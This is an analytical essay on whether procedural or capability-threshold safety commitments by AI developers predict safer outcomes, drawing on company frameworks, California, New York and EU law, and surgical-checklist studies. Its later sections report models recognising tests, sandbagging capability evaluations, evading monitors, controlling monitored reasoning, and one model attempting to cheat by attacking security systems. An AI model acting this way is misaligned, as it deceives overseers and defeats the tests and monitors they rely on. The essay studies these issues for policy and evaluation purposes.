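# Do procedural safety commitments predict safer outcomes from AI developers?

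## The two kinds of safety commitment

Companies that build the most capable AI models make public promises about severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out large cyberattacks or escaping its developer's control. Some promises are about process, such as testing a model before release, putting the results before a committee or publishing a report. Others depend on what the model can do, and commit the company to having protections in place or holding the model back once it has a specified dangerous ability. Nobody has yet tested which kind of promise goes with safer outcomes among AI developers. The evidence comes from the companies' short record and from older industries with similar promises, including chemical plants, certified workplaces and medical device makers.

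A *procedural commitment* is a promise to carry out a step, such as a review, sign-off, report or audit, whatever the step finds. A *capability threshold* is a defined level of dangerous ability in a model. It becomes an *if-then commitment* only when a company also promises what it will do at that level, as in "if a model can do X, we will have safeguard Y in place or stop". A *safeguard* is a measure that itself lowers risk, such as a misuse filter, a limit on access, or tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). Developers usually publish both kinds of commitment together in a *safety framework*, their policy for managing severe risks from their models.

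### How one framework combines them

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains an example of each. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A model at High must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and a model at Critical must also have them during development. The procedural commitment is that the Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders, reviews whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision.

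In practice a model is subject to both kinds of commitment. Staff test it and write a Capabilities Report on whether it has crossed a threshold. A Safeguards Report covers the protections and how well they work. The advisory group reads both reports, judges how much risk remains, and can recommend release, more testing or stronger protection. The threshold determines when the company must act, and the procedure determines who judges, on what evidence and with what record. OpenAI's announcement does not quantify "sufficiently minimize", so how strict the threshold is depends on the people applying it. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may also adjust its own requirements, provided that it says so publicly and judges that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

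Most frameworks mix the two kinds. The evaluation group METR compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found nine recurring elements. All twelve had safeguards for released models, some form of internal or external oversight, and a plan for updating the policy. Eleven covered the security of model weights. Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a release, and eight had conditions for halting development. Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had no capability thresholds, although Naver had a condition for halting release and NVIDIA had one for halting development. The least common element, found in seven frameworks, was a commitment to test in a way that draws out everything a model can do. This matters particularly for thresholds, because a test that underestimates a model can miss that it has crossed one.

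### Sorting real promises

Most commitments can be classified by asking whether the company could keep its promise and still release, with no added protection, a model that turned out to be dangerous. If it could, the promise is procedural. The examples below come from METR's collection, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet new legal duties.

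| Company | Promise | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Hold back a model at High until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk | Threshold |
| Meta | Stop development if a model reaches the critical risk level and mitigation fails | Threshold |
| Amazon | Apply "appropriate safeguards" once tests show that a model has crossed a critical threshold | Threshold, loosely worded |
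| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Run a suite of evaluations before deployment | Procedural |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Have the Safety Advisory Group review safeguards before leadership decides | Procedural |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Decide every six months whether the report on a leading model needs an update | Procedural |
| Magic | Develop detailed tests for dangerous capabilities before deploying frontier coding models | Procedural |
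| xAI | Thresholds, metrics and procedures that the company "may utilize" | Neither |

A promise to test before every release is procedural, because the company keeps it by running the tests, even if the results are alarming. It can look like a threshold commitment because the tests must come before the release. Magic's promise is slightly stronger, since it bars release until the tests exist, but it doesn't require the model to pass them. Thresholds cannot work without this kind of testing, but a promise to test doesn't commit the company to act on the results.

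A rule that the board must approve any release above capability level X is harder to classify. The level determines which models reach the board, but the board may approve a release with no new safeguard. By the definition above, this is a procedural commitment with a capability trigger. It would become an if-then commitment if it also allowed release only when outside testers had failed to break the misuse filter. OpenAI's advisory group review would be procedural in the same way if it stood alone, but it has more force because the Preparedness Framework also requires adequate safeguards at the High capability level.

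Wording can also weaken a threshold. Amazon's clause has the right form, but the word "appropriate" lets the company choose the safeguard after seeing the result. xAI's line, from the opening page of its framework, commits it to nothing, because "may" is consistent with anything the company does.

### From one policy to a dozen

METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. Sixteen companies took up the idea at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. Four more companies have joined since. Three of the eight paragraphs in the commitments concern thresholds. Companies would define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how they would keep risks below it, and not develop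 or deploy a model if they could not. The other five paragraphs cover risk assessment, continued investment, internal roles, public reporting and outside involvement. Thresholds can be based on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model.

By December 2025, the twelve companies in METR's comparison had published frameworks. These frameworks differ a good deal in substance, and they change over time. For example, METR's entry for Anthropic describes the policy before a substantial revision in 2026.

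The newest voluntary commitments tend to be procedural. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. It centres on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Under deadlines that followed in December, six companies are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of that month, and control standards and board reviews are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

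### What the law requires

California was the first American state to turn these practices into legal duties, with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heavier duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that describes its approach to ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessment, security and the risks of using models inside the company. With each new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment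 of risk from internal use. The section bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework.

Nearly all of these requirements are procedural. California sets no capability level at which a developer must act, and it specifies no safeguards. A company must describe how it defines its thresholds but can set them wherever it likes. But because a company must comply with its own framework, any if-then commitment it includes there is no longer purely voluntary, and the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. The company can still change the commitment, as long as it publishes any material change within 30 days and gives a justification. The risk of a penalty plausibly gives a cautious legal department a reason to prefer vague commitments to firm ones.

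Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), the bill text, defines these incidents narrowly. Three of the four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a material increase in catastrophic risk.

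New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, after the governor signed amendments in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, from the New York State Senate, repeats California's ten topics almost word for word but requires developers to describe how they handle them "in detail". It shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. It also bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which covers ownership and contacts rather than the model's safety. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and a developer that fails to follow its own framework commits a violation. The RAISE Act is therefore mainly procedural as well. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes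 AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, lawmakers dropped a requirement for outside audits from the bill. California's lawmakers had done the same with SB 53.

The European Union goes somewhat further. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets the binding EU AI Act. Measure 4.1 of the code requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk based on model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The code also expects companies to hold back a model whose risks they do not judge acceptable. These are threshold duties, although each company sets its own tiers and judges whether the risks are acceptable. Much of the rest is procedural. Commitment 8, for instance, requires companies to assign four kinds of responsibility (oversight, ownership, support and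 monitoring, and assurance), give the people who hold them adequate resources, and promote a healthy risk culture (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026).

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework serves as the company's framework under California law and as the public summary of its European one. OpenAI also keeps its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond legal requirements. The Frontier Governance Framework has three tiers of capability each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. Tier 2 for biology and chemistry uses the same language as the High level in the Preparedness Framework. There are no tiers yet for harmful manipulation, where OpenAI considers its approach exploratory. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model without further mitigation if the remaining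 risk exceeds acceptable levels.

That last rule is an if-then commitment, but the document pairs no tier with a specified safeguard and does not identify the tier at which risk becomes unacceptable. OpenAI decides that by "holistic judgment" of the evidence. It reports having treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule this out, which makes the judgment stricter. The procedural promises are much more exact, and an outsider could check several of them by comparing dates. OpenAI will document why it considers a model's risks acceptable, assess the whole framework at least once every 12 months, take material changes to a committee of the board, and publish those changes within 30 days.

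### The case for each kind

One of the main arguments for procedural duties is that they are easier to check. A state office can tell whether an incident report arrived within 72 hours, but it would have far more trouble establishing whether a model gives a novice "meaningful" help with a weapon. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends California's law on related grounds. Because companies hold much of the technical expertise, the law has them design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the means to verify their claims. John Bailey argues in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandated transparency is the right starting point because prescriptive rules cannot keep up with the technology.

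The other argument for procedures is that they can catch risks nobody listed. A threshold covers only the dangers a company thought of. In METR's comparison, Google DeepMind's framework covered five areas, including manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend), whereas Meta's covered two, cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, so a model that did severe harm through persuasion would not cross any of the framework's thresholds. A broad review before release, or a habit of investigating odd incidents, might still catch the problem. Narrower procedures lack this advantage. California's incident-reporting duty, for example, covers only four defined categories and would miss many unlisted risks.

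Critics of procedural commitments reply that a company can run the tests, get the committee's approval, publish the report, and still release exactly the model it would have released anyway, leaving no one safer. An if-then commitment, which bars release unless the safeguard is in place, is harder to satisfy on paper because it ties the company to a result. Critics also doubt how much checking takes place. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU gained its enforcement powers in August 2026 with an evaluation unit of 36 people. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders complaining that the most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations.

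However, the same complaint applies to thresholds, because at present the company usually chooses the level, runs the test and decides whether the safeguard is good enough. Three bills before the US Congress would change that by giving the government power to block dangerous models. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) judge the draft SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three because it would require models to meet government safety standards. Until one of the bills becomes law, resolving the dispute depends on how companies behave under promises they wrote themselves: how often a review changes what a company does with a model, and how often a crossed threshold leads to a safeguard that works.

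## How to tell whether a commitment predicts safety

A safety commitment reduces harm only if several things happen. The company must keep the commitment, and doing so must give it a safeguard it would otherwise have lacked. The safeguard must then work when someone attacks it or something goes wrong, so that fewer people are harmed or the harm is milder. Anyone can read the commitment, but these later steps are much harder to observe.

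OpenAI promises to hold back a model that reaches the High level in biology until its safeguards are sufficient. This promise could fail to prevent harm in several ways. Staff might wrongly rate the model below High. If they rate it correctly, they might still accept a weak misuse filter as sufficient. A filter that passed the company's own tests might fail against a user who keeps rewording a request. Even a filter that works prevents little harm if the same user can get the same help from another company's model.

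A promise to hold a review usually depends on more steps than a threshold commitment does. The committee has to meet, notice the danger and persuade executives to add a safeguard, which then has to work. Suppose, for illustration, that each step succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others. A commitment with three steps then delivers its benefit about 51% of the time, and one with five steps about 33%. A threshold commitment has fewer steps only if it is specific. If it requires "appropriate" safeguards, somebody still has to notice the danger and argue for a remedy.

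### Two forms of decoupling

Sociologists who study organisations call such breaks *decoupling*. The term dates from the 1970s and usually means a gap between policy and practice, where an organisation adopts a rule to satisfy outsiders and carries on as before. Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell argued in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012) that a gap between means and ends had become more common and more consequential. In this form of decoupling, people follow the policy, but it contributes little to the goal.

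Researchers have measured the gap between policy and practice in operating theatres. The World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team confirms aloud in three stages, before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the theatre. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* compared video of 45 gynaecological operations with the patients' records. The records showed that teams had completed 89% of the items, but the video showed that they had completed 47%. Teams carried out the first two stages in every operation and the last in 80%, so an auditor who asked only whether the checklist took place would have found almost full compliance.

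The gap between means and ends is harder to see, because the organisation does follow its policy. Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, interviewed the leaders of 200 randomly chosen charities in the San Francisco Bay Area about strategic planning. Ninety-three had a plan or were writing their first. Some charities lacked the will or the capacity to carry out their plans. Others planned routinely but struggled to connect planning with their main aims. The paper also gives the example of audits. These do take place, but organisations often handle them through special committees and officers at some distance from the core work.

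Bromley and Powell expected this second form to arise where the link between an organisation's practices and its goals is hard to see. AI safety reviews fit that description well, because nobody can observe how much a review lowered the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Bromley and Powell also thought this form would make organisations more complicated, keep them constantly reforming and draw resources away from their main goals.

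Outsiders can check procedural commitments fairly easily, but keeping them is probably less likely to improve safety than keeping to a threshold is. Developers are probably more likely to depart from thresholds in practice, especially when the wording is loose.

### A good sign need not be a cause

A regulator deciding which developer to inspect first only needs to know whether a commitment is a reliable sign of safety. Evidence of that can be useless to a legislature deciding whether to require the commitment of every developer, because the legislature needs to know whether it makes developers safer.

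Suppose ten careful developers each have one incident a year and ten careless ones each have three. Eight of the careful developers and two of the careless ones adopt a commitment that has no effect on incidents. The adopters then average 1.4 incidents a year, 46% fewer than the 2.6 averaged by the others. This is a *selection effect*, a difference that arises because safer organisations were more likely to make the commitment. The *treatment effect*, the difference the commitment itself caused, is zero. If a law made all twenty developers adopt the commitment, the number of incidents would stay the same, and the commitment would no longer distinguish the careful developers from the rest.

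Publishing a safety framework may already reveal less about a company than it used to. When publishing was voluntary, the choice revealed a little. California now requires a framework from every large frontier developer, so only the contents and the company's conduct can be informative.

Selection can also hide a benefit. Companies with the most capable models have the most dangerous products and tend to write the longest policies, so they could have more incidents than a small company with no policy even if their commitments prevent many. A fair comparison has to account for what each developer's models can do and how many people use them.

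### The surgical checklist

The surgical safety checklist shows how much the answer can depend on a study's design. It is mostly procedural, since the team promises to go through the items, but a few items are safeguards in themselves, such as giving antibiotics within the hour before the first cut. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients before and after the checklist was introduced at eight hospitals, in cities as different as Seattle, New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania, and found that deaths fell by almost half.

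A much larger test followed in Ontario, where the health ministry required hospitals to report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of operations before adoption with three months after it at 101 hospitals, all of which had adopted a checklist by September 2010.

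| | Eight-hospital pilot | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or procedures, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
| Statistically significant? | Yes, both | No, neither |

In Ontario, the estimated odds of death fell by 9%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. These figures are compatible with the checklist having a modest benefit, but not with it halving deaths.

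One explanation is that Ontario's hospitals adopted the checklist without really using it. They reported using it in 92% of operations in the spring of 2010 and in at least 98% from then on, but these figures were self-reported, and the ministry had not required formal team training. Haynes and his colleague Atul Gawande argued for this explanation in a debate with Urbach and the surgeon Justin Dimick, *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (2019). They pointed to England, where an early mandate with little support led to very high rates of documentation but inconsistent use. In Scotland, deaths after surgery fell 39% during a carefully supported programme. There was no similar change among patients admitted without an operation, so a general improvement in care is a less likely explanation. The Scottish programme included more than the checklist, so we can't attribute the whole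 fall to the checklist.

The pilot may also have exaggerated the benefit. Each hospital had a local project leader, management support and a full-time data collector, and people often work more carefully when they know they are being studied (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the room made no difference to the results, but staff in the unobserved operations also knew about the study. At one hospital, complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0% even though the share of patients who received all six measured safety steps stayed at 94%. The new team briefings might explain this, but so might the attention. At another, the share of patients who received antibiotics properly rose from 30% to 96% and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%, so the checklist plausibly reduced infections by improving antibiotic use.

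Urbach and Dimick mainly emphasised selection. In South Carolina, a voluntary checklist programme had no effect on deaths statewide, but deaths fell 22% in the hospitals that completed it. Those hospitals may have been improving anyway. At a Dutch hospital, the odds of death fell by more than half among patients whose teams completed every item, with no clear fall among patients overall. Teams may skip items when a patient is in serious trouble, which would make full completion look protective even if it did nothing. Haynes and Gawande accepted that such studies may select for "improvers", but replied that motivated teams still need good tools.

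They also objected that Ontario's study covered only a short period and included many minor operations with little risk of death. The second objection is partly fair, because 61% of the procedures were outpatient. But when Urbach and colleagues analysed inpatients separately, the death rate fell from 1.71% to 1.58%, which was not statistically significant either. Longer study periods also gave similar results.

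Better-designed studies have not settled the question. According to Urbach and Dimick, the one published randomised trial, in two hospitals, found fewer complications but no statistically clear fall in deaths. It also excluded patients in the checklist group whose teams had not complied, which reintroduces selection bias. In *Safety of surgery*, González Mariño (2024) assessed three meta-analyses (studies that pool other studies' results). All three linked the checklist to roughly a quarter lower mortality, but they relied mostly on observational studies, and González Mariño rated confidence in the meta-analyses as "critically low".

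The checklist probably helps when it comes with training and changes the care patients receive, and a mandate that relies on self-reported compliance probably achieves less. An AI developer that writes its own safety framework, then staffs and funds it, resembles a pilot hospital. Its record would be a poor guide to what happens when a law requires a reluctant competitor to adopt the same framework.

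### What to count

Surgeons agree that deaths are the outcome to measure, and hospitals rarely fail to record one. AI developers have no equivalent measure. Incidents that cause serious harm are closest to what matters, but they are rare, and the number recorded depends on how hard people look for them.

Two medical reviews illustrate how looking harder for a problem can raise its recorded rate. *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury*, a review of research on preventing blood clots, compared clot rates in different groups of patients. The rate was 5.5% where doctors tested only patients with clinical signs of a clot, 15.1% in a group that had a scheduled scan on the seventh day, and 20.7% in a group scanned twice a week. Each of the two higher figures comes from a single group, so other differences may have contributed, but extra searching would produce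 this pattern. *Beyond the operating room*, a review of infections after bowel surgery, cites a study in which hospitals with better audits also had higher recorded infection rates.

A developer that monitors its models closely will likewise find more misuse and strange behaviour than one that monitors them little, and it will appear less safe if it reports honestly. This bias can change over time. The bowel surgery review describes two studies in which infections fell as hospitals kept up their monitoring, and the benefit was easier to see after the fifth year. Better detection can raise the count at first, before it leads to improvements. The oldest AI safety framework is little more than three years old, so a simple before-and-after comparison might count early detections as failures.

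Researchers can reduce this bias by comparing only events that are hard to hide, such as a public leak of model weights, or by using incidents that outsiders discovered. They can also ask how much monitoring each company did to arrive at its count. These steps are difficult while companies decide most of what to disclose.

*Near misses*, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, are more common and so provide more data. They are also more prone to reporting bias, since companies can usually keep them private. And frequent, minor events may be a poor guide to rare, severe ones. *Hospital-Acquired Condition Rate of Admitting Facility Does Not Predict Mortality* reports that, among trauma patients, a hospital's rate of certain complications did not predict deaths. The paper also reviews American rules that cut payments to hospitals with high complication rates. The targeted complications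 fell from 99 to 86 per 1,000 discharges between 2014 and 2017, but deaths within 30 days did not decline after the penalties began. If AI regulators rewarded companies for low near-miss counts, the counts might similarly fall without any improvement in safety.

Testing model behaviour avoids the shortage of data, because testers can put the same thousand dangerous requests to every company's model. However, a developer can train its model on similar requests, and some models may behave better when a situation looks like a test. The results also cover only part of the risk, since a model that refuses every dangerous request may still be stored on a poorly protected server.

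Delaying a release costs a company money, so it shows more convincingly than a document that the company takes its commitment seriously. But companies also postpone products for commercial or technical reasons, and can present these delays as caution. A developer that builds its safeguards early may never need to delay, so an absence of delays could mean that it prepared very well or that nobody enforces its commitment.

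*Expert risk estimates* are the only measure here that directly covers catastrophes that have not yet happened. But they can be circular, because experts outside a company know it largely through its published policies and reports, and impressive commitments may themselves lead to a low risk estimate. Rankings of AI developers that rely on expert judgment have the same problem. One remedy is to show the experts test results and descriptions of safeguards with the company's name and promises removed.

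### How much data a comparison would need

Even with perfect reporting, there may be too few developers for incident counts to show whether a commitment works. Suppose developers without the commitment average *a* incidents a year each, and developers with it average *b*. If incidents occur independently and at a steady rate, the variance of the count in any period equals its average. Over *n* developer-years in each group (ten developers observed for two years make 20), the difference between the two measured rates has a variance of (*a* + *b*)/*n*.

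Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference where none exists, and want an 80% chance (the study's *power*) of detecting one that does. For that, the true difference must be about 2.8 times its standard error, where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 for the first requirement and 0.84 for the second. Squaring and rearranging gives the formula in *Sample Size Rates*, notes that draw on a handbook for trials against tropical diseases:

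n = 7.84 × (a + b) / (a − b)²

If the commitment halves the rate from 1 incident a year to 0.5, the formula gives 7.84 × 1.5 / 0.25, or about 47 developer-years in each group. The last column below assumes that researchers could split the twenty companies that have joined the Seoul commitments into two groups of ten.

| Yearly incidents per developer | Developer-years needed in each group | Years of waiting with ten developers in each |
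|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 0.5 | 47 | 5 |
| From 1 to 0.8 | 353 | 35 |
| From 0.1 to 0.05 | 470 | 47 |
| From 0.1 to 0.01 | 106 | 11 |
| From 0.01 to 0.005 | 4,700 | 470 |

The number of incidents matters more than the number of companies. To detect a halving of the incident rate, researchers need about 47 incidents in one group and 24 in the other. That might be feasible for minor incidents, but for catastrophes it would mean waiting for dozens of the events the safeguards are meant to prevent.

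Detecting a difference would take longer than the table suggests, because companies do not divide into equal groups. All twelve developers in METR's comparison had procedural commitments, so there was no group without them to compare against. Sorting the developers by whether they had capability thresholds gives groups of nine and three. With groups of those sizes, the same method shows that it would take about 12 years to detect a fall from 1 incident a year to 0.5, and about 122 years to detect a fall from 0.1 to 0.05. The formula also treats incidents as independent. If one new method of attack works against several companies' models in the same month, those incidents provide less information than the same number of independent ones.

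For the same reason, the absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence for any kind of commitment. Twelve developers accumulate about 40 developer-years in a little over three years, roughly the time since Anthropic published the first policy. If none of them had a catastrophe in that time, the true rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as 0.075 catastrophes per developer per year, or nearly one a year across all twelve.

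Studies of certified firms can draw on larger counts of actual harm because they cover industries with many more firms. For AI developers, there is more evidence about the steps between a commitment and its effect on harm. Each major release is a chance to check whether a test result led to the promised safeguard, and an outside team can attack a single safeguard thousands of times in a week.

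## Capability thresholds: from test result to required safeguard

To keep a threshold commitment, a company defines a dangerous ability, tests its models for it, judges whether a model has it, and, if it does, applies the promised safeguards or holds the model back. An error at any step can leave a dangerous model in use with too little protection. If the error is in one of the first three steps, the company may not know about it.

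Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from May 2025 to February 2026, set out the steps from test result to required safeguard in unusual detail. One threshold concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reached this threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use such a weapon.

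Anthropic ran a full assessment if a model was much more capable than the last one it had fully tested, meaning that it performed as though trained with at least four times the computing power, or that six months of improved techniques had accumulated. Staff had to map the ways an attacker might use the model, test for the skills each use would require, show that a realistic attacker could not get much more out of the model than staff had, and forecast how the results might change before the next round. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who ran the policy, then decided whether the evidence put the model safely below the threshold.

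If the evidence did not show that a model was below a capability threshold, Anthropic would treat the model as having crossed it, so an inconclusive test triggered safeguards. For the weapons threshold, these were the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, one set against misuse and another against theft of the model's weights by most non-state attackers. If Anthropic could not put these protections or an equivalent stopgap in place, it promised to withdraw a released model, or to delete weights it could not secure. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until its security met the standard.

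### Capability and risk

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, whereas a *risk threshold* describes how much danger is acceptable, for example a one-in-a-million chance each year of an AI-assisted attack that kills thousands. Risk depends on the model's capability, who can use it, how well its safeguards work, how many people want to cause harm and what other tools they have. The same model poses far less risk in a sealed laboratory than when anyone can download it.

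OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) pairs each capability with a risk. In biology, a model reaches the High level if it can meaningfully help novices, and the corresponding risk is that terrorist attacks with known agents become more likely and more frequent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets no numerical limit on the acceptable probability of such harm.

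Companies mostly set thresholds on capability because they can test for it. Nobody can measure the yearly probability of an AI-assisted epidemic, but testers can find out within weeks or months whether a model helps volunteers plan laboratory work. Chemical safety law also uses a proxy for risk, applying stricter duties to sites that hold more than a set quantity of a dangerous substance. But a company may set the threshold too high, and then it can follow its own rule perfectly and still run a risk it would have rejected had it considered the risk directly.

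### Definitions that leave room for judgment

OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The framework does not give a number for "many" or define "hardened", so two careful reviewers could reach different conclusions from the same test results.

A concretely worded threshold can still be hard to test. Under version 2.2, a model reached one of Anthropic's thresholds for AI research if it could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher. People at the company know what such a researcher does, but the job involves months of work and most tests last hours. In a February entry in its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and relied on more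 subjective assessments than it would like. The company still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised a few months earlier.

Two weeks later, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the threshold with a test of whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year. Readers pointed out that this could refer either to progress as a whole or to researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic specified that it meant progress as a whole.

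Anthropic changed the definition again in July, in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in pace, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress. This second condition would not be met if AI greatly sped up research but something else slowed it down enough to keep the overall pace the same. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

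### What a passed test is worth

Even with a clear definition, a test can miss a dangerous model or wrongly flag a safe one. Suppose a company thinks, before testing, that its new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. Its test catches 70% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. For 1,000 such models, 200 of them dangerous, the table compares this test with a weaker one that catches only 40% of dangerous models.

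| | Test catches 70% | Test catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass | 60 | 120 |
| Safe models that pass | 720 | 720 |
| All models that pass | 780 | 840 |
| Chance that a model which passed is dangerous | 7.7% | 14.3% |

In general, if *p* is the chance of danger before the test, *s* the share of dangerous models the test catches and *f* the share of safe models it flags, the chance that remains after a pass is

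p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

A pass on the better test cuts the risk from 20% to 7.7%, which is useful but far from ruling it out. A pass on the weaker test leaves most of the original risk. The company would also struggle to tell which test it had, because 78% of models pass the better one and 84% pass the weaker one, and no developer releases enough models to notice the difference.

A model that fails the better test is dangerous 64% of the time, and one that fails the weaker test is dangerous 50% of the time, so a failed test is not conclusive either. Under Anthropic's rule of acting on doubt, some safe models will therefore get expensive safeguards they do not need.

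More testing helps if the tests make mistakes for different reasons. If a model passes two tests that each catch 70% of dangerous models, and the tests' errors are independent, the remaining risk that it is dangerous is 2.7%. If both tests make the same errors, the risk stays at 7.7% after the second pass.

### Why tests miss dangerous models

Tests sometimes fail to show everything a model can do. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low. OpenAI treats any one-off test as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to prompt it or connect it to better tools. Both companies planned to test versions of their models with most of the trained-in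 refusals removed, since a model that refuses to answer a question about pathogens may still be able to answer it.

A newer problem is that a model may recognise when it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and warned that dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. A model that deliberately does badly in a capability test is *sandbagging*. Sandbagging lowers the share of dangerous models that a test catches, as in the drop from 70% to 40% above. It can also defeat several tests for the same reason, so passing many tests may be little better evidence that a model lacks dangerous abilities than passing one.

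OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that a leading model, GPT-6 Astra, could strategically underperform, or sandbag, without being caught when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors. Astra was also better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its written reasoning, which the monitors read. OpenAI does not report that Astra sandbagged unprompted. Sandbagging did not keep Astra below the highest cybersecurity threshold, which it reached.

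Test awareness also makes tests of good behaviour harder to interpret. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and left them a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests, and Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra's score of zero could mean that it is much better behaved or that it is better at recognising when it is being tested.

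OpenAI's framework suggests that testers respond to sandbagging either by looking for methods that overcome it or by assuming that the model's capability matches a cautious upper estimate. The second approach works even when nobody knows how to detect sandbagging, but it means applying safeguards to models that may not need them.

### The incentive not to declare

A company usually judges for itself whether its model has crossed a capability threshold. If it decides the model has, it must pay for safeguards and may have to delay a release or stop training. Vague definitions and inconclusive tests let it decide that the model falls just short, even when the people deciding are honest.

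Anthropic came to regard this as a serious flaw in its policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI, lists it among the company's reasons for the 2026 rewrite. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, described enormous pressure inside the company to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions, but he had felt the pressure and expected it to grow.

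The pressure to deny that a model has crossed a threshold depends on what the threshold requires. Staff have little reason to resist if the company must add a misuse filter that engineers have already built. But if it must stop development for years, almost everyone there has a reason to find the evidence unconvincing. So companies may be least likely to declare that a model has crossed the thresholds with the most severe consequences, even though those thresholds look strongest in a written policy. Outside testers could reduce this problem, provided that the company does not make the final decision about what their results mean.

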